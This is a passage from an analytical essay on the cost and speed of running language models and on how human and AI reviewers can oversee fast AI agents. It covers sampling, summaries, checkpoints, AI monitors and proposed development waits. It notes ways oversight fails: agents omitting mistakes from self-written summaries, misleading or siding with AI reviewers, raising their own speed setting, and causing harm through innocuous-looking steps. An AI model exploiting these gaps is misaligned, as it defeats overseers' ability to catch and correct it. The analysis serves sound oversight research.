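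Serving one user this way wastes most of the hardware, because the chip does the arithmetic much faster than it fetches the weights. By Erdil's simplest formula, an H100 could do the arithmetic for about 300 users in the time it takes to fetch the weights once. Providers therefore serve users in batches that share each fetch.

Larger batches still slow everyone down, because some of the data belongs to one user only. For each conversation, the chips keep a store of intermediate results from the text so far, known as the *KV cache*, and they have to fetch that for every token as well. If each store takes up one gigabyte (an invented figure), a batch of *b* users needs 100 + *b* gigabytes per token, so

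tokens per second for each user = 26,800 / (100 + *b*)

Erdil assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, or $16 for all eight.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for all users | Chip rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 265 | $16.75 |
| 10 | 244 | 2,436 | $1.82 |
| 100 | 134 | 13,400 | $0.33 |
| 300 | 67 | 20,100 | $0.22 |

Doubling each user's speed from 67 to 134 tokens a second raises the cost of a token by half. Almost doubling it again, to 265, makes a token 50 times as expensive.

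Models like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which use only some of their weights for each token, lose part of the benefit of sharing. Different users need different weights, so a larger batch has to fetch more of them. If each token needed a random thirty-second of the weights, ten users would together need about 27% of the weights, and a hundred about 96%.

Speed can therefore fall as a model gains users. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay reports that one version of GPT-4 wrote about 50 tokens a second shortly after its release and 20 later. More users sharing the chips would explain this, though the commenter doesn't give a cause.

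### Why more chips stop helping

A provider can also spread the weights over more chips, so that each has less to fetch. But the chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes a minimum time no matter how little data it carries.

In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is fastest on 26 chips, at 234 tokens a second. On 52 chips it slows to about 209 tokens a second, because the extra time spent on exchanges is greater than the time saved on fetching. The same kind of delay limits a brain emulation on today's AI chips to roughly five times human speed.

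Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, gives a rule of thumb for models that use all their weights for every token. Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. An overseer with a hundredth as many weights as the system it watches could therefore write about ten times as fast on the same kind of chip, though it would probably understand less of what it read.

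Providers can get around part of the limit with *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model always keeps a token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the small model does. If the small model gives the word "cat" a probability of 60% and the large model gives it 30%, the large model keeps a drafted "cat" half the time. When it rejects a token, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the small model does, and the small model starts drafting again from there. The final text has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

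If the small model drafts five tokens at a time and the large one has an 80% chance of accepting each, each pass through the large model's weights produces an average of about 3.4 tokens. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from Meta, for about the same cost per token.

Here a slow model can check a fast one without delaying it because the slow model has an exact standard, the probabilities it would have used itself. People who check whether an AI's plan is safe have no such standard.

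### The price of speed in late 2026

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at several levels of service.

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Price compared with standard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $25 | 0.5 | The answer may come hours later |
| Standard | $50 | 1 | About 47 tokens a second |
| Fast mode | $100 | 2 | Up to 2.5 times standard |

The 2.5-times figure is the maximum given in OpenAI's *Fast mode*. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists 84 tokens a second, about 1.8 times the standard rate.

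Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $40 per million output tokens, or $80 for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also costs $80 in fast mode, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. In April 2026, Parameter reported that Google was offering half-price batch service with a wait of up to 24 hours and charging 75 to 100% extra for urgent requests.

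The premium used to be much higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup. For Claude Opus 4.8, it cost twice the standard price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*.

A token costs twice as much in fast mode as at standard speed. If the cost of running a model rose in proportion to its speed, as Hanson assumes for emulations, the cost per token would be the same in both modes. The difference is larger per hour because a faster model also writes more. GPT-6 Astra can write about $8.50 worth of tokens in an hour at standard speed and about $30 worth in fast mode, at 84 tokens a second. That is 3.6 times the hourly cost for 1.8 times the speed. Input tokens add to both figures, but the totals are still far below the $40,000 an hour that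 djbinder's memo estimates for an emulation at about five times human speed.

Prices are only a loose guide to what speed costs the provider. Google will double the batch price of one of its Gemini models on 1 January 2027, when a temporary discount ends, but its chips won't become slower or more expensive that day. Anthropic's cut from six times to twice the standard price may also reflect competition as much as better engineering.

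Providers charge less for batch requests because customers let them choose when to do the work. A request waits until the provider has room for it, and the model may then write the answer as quickly as usual.

### Chips built for speed

Different hardware has produced much higher speeds. The chip maker Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory on it, so the weights stay on the chip. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on these processors at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the model's standard speed and about 89 times Steinhardt's figure for human thought.

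All the weights have to fit on the wafers, including those that a given token doesn't use. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill 37 wafers. OpenAI gave no price in its announcement and limited access to selected customers, promising wider access as capacity grew. It has since extended the service to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* calls that version an alpha, or early test.

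Smaller models can be both fast and cheap on this hardware. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Cerebras was running an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights at over 3,000 tokens a second for $0.69 per million output tokens. Claude 4 Opus, a more expensive model that Cerebras considered comparable, wrote about 56 tokens a second.

When a model writes faster, the whole job speeds up by a smaller factor. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished office tasks 5.6 times as fast in Cerebras' tests. If the model was writing 14 times as fast and the rest of the work, such as running programs and opening files, didn't speed up, Amdahl's law implies that writing had taken up about 88% of the original time. In that case, the model would finish the tasks less than nine times as fast even if writing took no time.

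### Copies or speed

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. Under a rule in Steinhardt's essay, a provider can replace *k*³ copies with one that runs *k*² times as fast. If *k* is 5, 125 copies running at five times human speed become one copy running at 125 times human speed. That copy does as much work as 25 of the original ones, so total output falls by four fifths.

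Steinhardt expected that, in 2030, the computing power used to train a leading model would be enough for the model to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If 1.8 million copies ran at five times human speed, each would finish a year's work in 2.4 months. Steinhardt adds that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. But by his own rule for trading copies for speed, the same hardware could run only 14,400 copies at that speed. Together they would do 14,400 years of work in three days and would need 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

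The forecast for the speed of a single copy has done better. In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, roughly the pace of human thought, and Steinhardt's middle estimate for 2030 was five times that pace. GPT-6 Astra passed that estimate in 2026 at standard speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast service is already close to 125 times the pace of human thought, but it uses a different method from the one Steinhardt expected. Steinhardt thought providers would split the work over many ordinary chips, which would let them quadruple a model's speed each time they doubled the cost per token. Epoch AI points out that delays between chips prevent this. Under that rule, running 2.5 times as fast would add only 58% to the cost of a token, but customers pay 100% more.

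The best choice for someone using a model as an overseer depends on how much of the work is serial. If the model has to write a million tokens of serial reasoning about one long argument, GPT-6 Astra takes almost six hours at standard speed and costs $50 in output tokens. Fast mode cuts the time to 3.3 hours but raises the price to $100. At 750 tokens a second, the same work would take 22 minutes.

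Now suppose the overseer has to write 1,000 tokens about each of a thousand unrelated records. A thousand copies running at standard speed would finish in about 21 seconds, also for $50. If the overseer can wait until tomorrow for the answers, batch service would do the same work for $25.

Running extra copies of a model can sometimes save time on a single problem. Branwen's *LLMs can be faster* suggests having a model pursue several short lines of thought at once and keeping the best. This works well when a good answer is easy to recognise, but less well for an overseer who needs one long, connected examination.

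### What this means for slowing AI down

Slowing a language model is technically trivial and requires no retraining. The provider can delay each token, make requests wait in a queue, or process more requests in each batch.

Long pauses are cheap too. Running an emulation slowly still means paying for the memory that holds its mind, but a provider can delete a paused conversation's KV cache and rebuild it later by having the model reread the text. For the same Gemini model, Google charges $0.50 an hour to store the cache for a million tokens and $0.375 to read a million tokens in batch service. If a pause lasts longer than about 40 minutes, deleting the cache and rereading the text costs less than keeping the cache.

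Slowing a model by enlarging its batches saves money. In the example with eight chips, going from 10 users to 300 cuts each copy's speed by almost three quarters and the cost per token by 88%. But the chips produce eight times as much text in total, so a provider could truthfully announce that it had slowed down its AI while running far more of it.

A speed limit on each copy therefore restrains only serial work. It would slow an intruder that has to break into a network's computers one after another. But if a thousand computers are exposed to the internet, a thousand slow copies can attack them all at the same time.

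To reduce the total amount of thinking, a provider would have to limit the total number of tokens that all copies of a model produce, and leave some of its chips idle. Idle chips still cost money, so the provider would always have a reason to start using them again. It could also get around a token limit by switching to a model that does more with each token. A limit on computing power would be harder to avoid this way.

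Customers would also push for more speed. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 were consistent with a token's value rising with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much. This estimate is indirect, since providers may have chosen those speeds for other reasons. But if it is roughly right, a provider that slowed its models for safety would lose customers to faster competitors.

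Who can change the speed setting also matters. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an individual user can turn on fast mode with a one-word command, but in a business account it stays off until an account owner allows it. OpenAI lets customers choose a speed for each request by filling in one field. An AI agent with permission to send such requests could fill in that field itself, so a speed limit meant for safety has to be set where the agent can't change it.

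## AI agents at work: how reviewers keep up, and proposals to make AI wait

An AI *agent* is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running programs or sending emails. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second, about twice the standard speed of GPT-6 Astra, produces about 4,500 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, someone reading without a break could read about a nineteenth of what this agent writes.

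### Why the number of copies matters as much as speed

A reading speed of 238 words a minute is about 5.3 tokens a second. If *N* copies of an agent each write *v* tokens a second, then reading everything as it appears takes

readers = *N* × *v* / 5.3

| Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 750 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 1,000 |
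| 1,000 | 100 | 19,000 |

Doubling the number of copies adds as much reading as doubling their speed. A company that slowed a thousand copies to human reading speed would still need a thousand readers. If it had only one, each copy would have to slow to about one token every three minutes, or 14 words an hour. Agents also run at night and at weekends, and a person who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of that time. The company would therefore have to employ about 79 people to read the output of each copy that ran at 100 tokens a second.

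These figures overstate the work because an agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to finish and writes a good deal that nobody needs to see, such as attempts it later abandons. They also understate it, because checking takes longer than reading. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that programmers removed a smaller share of defects when they reviewed faster. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught a little over half of the defects. If a line of code takes ten tokens, an agent that wrote nothing but code would keep 180 reviewers busy at 200 lines an hour, and they would still miss many of its mistakes. The programmers in the study were reviewing their own small programs, so the results are only a rough guide to reviewing an agent's code.

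### What people check in practice

Reviewers don't read everything that AI agents produce. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on what they do instead. It covers millions of interactions with the company's models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, including both Claude Code, its programming agent, and agents built by customers.

In Claude Code, the median stretch of unattended work, from when the agent started to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent writing 100 tokens a second for 45 minutes would produce about 200,000 words, which would take a person 14 hours to read.

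Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction.

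The reasons for interrupting suggest that users were mostly managing the work and seldom guarding against danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These stops are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they don't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong or inclined to avoid correction.

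Among customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with a person involved is probably below 73%.

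Agents have since taken on more work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 40 hours to review eight times as much with the same care.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured the same change by how long agents ran. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once. If the agents wrote 100 tokens a second throughout, each researcher would need about 59 working days to read one day's output from their agents.

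Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. These findings don't show how much of the agents' code anyone read, because people can steer an agent without checking its work.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the ones researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Suppose 100 such tasks would each take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt at one takes half an hour.

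| Tasks the agents complete | Hours spent checking | Hours spent redoing failures | Total, compared with 300 hours unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 50 | 231 | 281 |
| 46% | 50 | 162 | 212 |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Checking makes up less than a fifth of the human work when agents succeed 23% of the time, but more than 60% when they succeed 90% of the time. At the higher rate, nine checks out of ten find nothing wrong. As agents become more reliable, an owner can save more by skipping the check, and a reviewer finds it harder to stay alert for the remaining failures.

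### Ways to review less

Most oversight methods save time by having the reviewer look at only some of what the agent does. They differ in what the reviewer sees and whether the agent has to wait. Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes, writes 200,000 words and takes 500 actions, four of them irreversible. The per-action review times below are guesses.

| Method | Human time | Time the agent waits |
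|---|---|---|
| Read everything afterwards | 14 hours | None |
| Approve every action, at 30 seconds each | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Approve the irreversible actions, at 2 minutes each | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Examine the result at a checkpoint | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Read a random 5% afterwards | 43 minutes | None |
| Read a 500-word summary | 2 minutes | None |
| Examine the 1% of actions that an AI reviewer flags | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

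Requiring a person to approve every action slows the agent to that person's pace. Someone who has to answer 500 requests in an afternoon will probably start approving them without looking, even though this should be the safest of these methods because a person sees each action before it happens. For this reason, Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether they can step in when necessary. The company sells the agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but the number of requests a reviewer would face supports its argument. The argument is weakest for irreversible actions, because people can't undo them by stepping in afterwards.

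Reviewers have much less to check if agents ask for approval only before irreversible actions, but a person, or more likely a program, must recognise those actions in advance. An agent can also do serious damage through steps that each look harmless and reversible, such as copying a password and using it an hour later.

*Checkpoints* let an agent work freely up to a set point, such as finishing a plan or being ready to install new software, and then make it wait for a person. They also limit how many agents one person can manage. If an agent works for a time *T* and its result then takes a time *R* to review, one person can keep

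1 + *T*/*R*

agents busy, because each agent needs the reviewer for *R* out of every *T* + *R*. With 45 minutes of work and 15 minutes of review, that is four agents. If the agents become three times as fast, *T* falls to 15 minutes and the reviewer can manage only two. The owner can leave the faster agents idle for half the time or shorten the reviews to five minutes, and shorter reviews cost nothing until something goes wrong.

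Sampling doesn't delay the agent at all. If a reviewer reads a random share *p* of the records, and signs of misbehaviour appear in *k* of them, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

One full-time reader covers about 5.3% of what a single copy writes, and so has a 42% chance of seeing a problem that appears in ten records and a 93% chance if it appears in fifty. With a thousand copies and still only one reader, the chance for fifty records falls to about 0.25%. Sampling is a good way to find repeated behaviour but a poor defence against something an agent would do only once, and the reviewer usually finds out after it has happened.

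Summaries save reviewers the most time, but whoever condenses a 200,000-word record into 500 words decides what the reviewer will know. If the agent writes its own summary, it will leave out any mistake it hasn't noticed and anything it wants to hide. Reviewers can check the summary against a random part of the full record, which at least makes omissions risky for the agent. Reviewers also have to read the summaries. Knight Capital's staff received 97 short emails about the fault that ruined the firm, but generally didn't read them when they arrived.

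### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers already provide the kind of fast oversight that supporters of brain emulation hoped for. A second model reads what the agent writes or is about to do, and can let an action through, block it or pass it to a person. It can work at the agent's speed or faster, because a language model reads much faster than it writes. A company that runs a thousand agents can also run a thousand reviewers, so adding agents doesn't overwhelm the reviewers as it would a human team.

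Agents already do similar work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs the company's models. Agents may find it easier to notice a problem than to build something that works. However, an AI might try to mislead the agent monitoring it, which a training run doesn't do, so the 79% figure may overstate how well agents would monitor other AIs.

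Human time remains scarce even with good AI reviewers. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the reviewer catches 90 of the harmful ones, misses ten, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A person would then have about 10,100 flags to check, of which only 90 are correct. At two minutes each, this would take more than eight working weeks. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would take less than a week, but a reviewer that raises fewer false alarms will usually miss more harmful actions too.

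The owner also needs a reason to trust the reviewer. People are as slow relative to the reviewer as they are to the agent, so adding a reviewer doesn't close the speed gap between people and AI. But it lets people do their thinking in advance. They can test one reviewer for months before relying on it, which they couldn't do for each of a million actions. As long as the reviewer's weights stay the same, what they learn applies to every copy.

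Testers can mix known bad actions into ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer catches. A high score is good evidence that the reviewer catches the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, but weaker evidence that it catches other kinds. A reviewer built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, as copies of an emulation would, so Drexler's advice to use differently designed parts applies here too. The agent's text may also influence the reviewer, much as the prisoner's letters influence Vinge's guards. And if the reviewer has aims of its own, it might side with the agent. Changing the reviewer's speed wouldn't make it more trustworthy.

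### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people for loans. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

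The duty does not require people to read or approve everything. The strictest rule is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other systems, the oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system operates.

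Article 14 sets no limit on a system's speed and no minimum time for a decision. A firm might give one employee a stop button for a system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour and conclude that it has complied. A regulator could answer that nobody can effectively oversee 10,000 decisions an hour, but no court has settled the question yet. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Many programming agents will fall outside the high-risk category.

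### Making the next model wait

The methods so far deal with what a model does once it is running. Another approach is to make its developers wait before using it for certain work. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a possible US law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the other parts of the proposal, including risk assessments whenever such a model starts training, compulsory outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, and limits on models whose safety has not kept pace with their abilities.

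The wait is a response to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Shortly before that, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for compulsory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

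The best argument for a wait measured in days is that faster AI researchers can't shorten it. Suppose a company now takes 180 days to develop each model. A 90-day wait would raise that to 270 days, 1.5 times as long. If AI researchers later cut development to ten days, the same wait would raise it to 100 days, ten times as long. The wait would therefore slow development proportionally much more in the situation Amodei fears than at today's pace. By Amdahl's law, it would also limit how much AI researchers could speed up the whole process.

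The amount of review that fits into the wait depends on the number of reviewers. The table assumes 100 people who each read for 40 hours a week, and an AI model that writes 100 tokens a second.

| Wait | Most model generations in a year | Working hours for each reviewer | Words that 100 reviewers can read | Time one copy takes to write them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 80 | 114 million | 18 days |
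| 60 days | 6 | 343 | 490 million | 76 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 514 | 734 million | 113 days |

In 90 days, a hundred people could read slightly more than a single copy writes over the same period. No realistic wait would let people read most of what a new model produces, so they would have to use the time to choose good tests, study surprising results and fix the problems they found. Three months is long enough to run many experiments and for outside experts to repeat some of them, but too short for work that depends on one person following a very long argument.

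The power to stop a company after the wait may matter more than the length of the wait. If a company can go ahead after 90 days whatever reviewers have found, reviewers have time to discover a danger but no way to act on it. The wait would then help mainly with problems the company already wanted to fix. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei's outline would also let the government block training or releases.

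### Anthropic's shorter wait

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to use the time to improve alignment and protect the models' weights from theft, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. This adds reviewers as well as time, and doubling both would allow four times as much parallel work.

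In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He wants the driver to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to become overwhelming. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

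That difference is large enough to matter, and it favours the legal proposal over Anthropic's experiment. Häggström's objection still weighs against both, since a slower car eventually reaches the edge if the driver never learns where the edge is. A wait helps only if reviewers use it to learn something that changes what the company does next.

### Sacks's objection and the pressure from rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules could not work for the many small models businesses adapt for their own use.

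This worry is reasonable for audits and paperwork, which can cost a small company almost as much as a large one, but it is less convincing for the wait. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a business that adapts a small model for its accounts department wouldn't be using a much more capable new system to build the next one. The leading company would lose the most from the wait, because its competitors could catch up in the meantime. A government could still lower the threshold later until smaller firms had to comply.

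Sacks would rather rely on liability. In September he argued that the fear of lawsuits over defective products should discipline AI companies, without a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability lets each company decide how much review its product needs, and a firm that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to hire reviewers. But courts act after the harm. That works tolerably well for a faulty toaster, but it wouldn't help with a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or one that left nobody able to sue.

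A company that waits alone may fall behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait delayed US companies by its full length and Chinese companies never waited, two to four waits would use up that lead. In June, according to Fortune, Anthropic supported a pause, which is a stronger measure than a wait, only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. By early December 2026 the US had a voluntary accord between the labs, signed at the White House, but no law that required anyone to wait.

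### What AI does during the wait

The models keep running while people review them. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model, each writing 100 tokens a second, which is roughly 12 times the pace of human thought by Steinhardt's figure. In 90 days the copies would together do about 2,900 subjective years of thinking, although no single chain of thought could last longer than about three subjective years. A hundred reviewers would have less than 25 years in total, even if they never slept.

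Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only the new model, and only research meant to make future models more capable. The previous model can continue that research, and the new one can work on safety and security. That work could be very useful, since Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems. But the two kinds of research are hard to separate. A better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning makes the model safer, and may also help developers train a more capable one.

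Restricted work can easily move elsewhere, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it limited its Astra models to more secure computers because early evidence suggested that they might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training runs OpenAI analysed. Other models' use rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the reduction because they had been using far more computing power than Astra. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

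The restriction still worked, because it was meant to keep one dangerous model in a safer place. A waiting period, by contrast, is meant to let people catch up, and it would achieve much less if the company used the idle chips to run the previous model on the same research. To prevent this, a law would have to cover all the AI research a company does during the wait, or limit the computing power it may spend on building the next model. Regulators would then need to see how the company was using its chips, which is one practical reason to have evaluators inside the labs.
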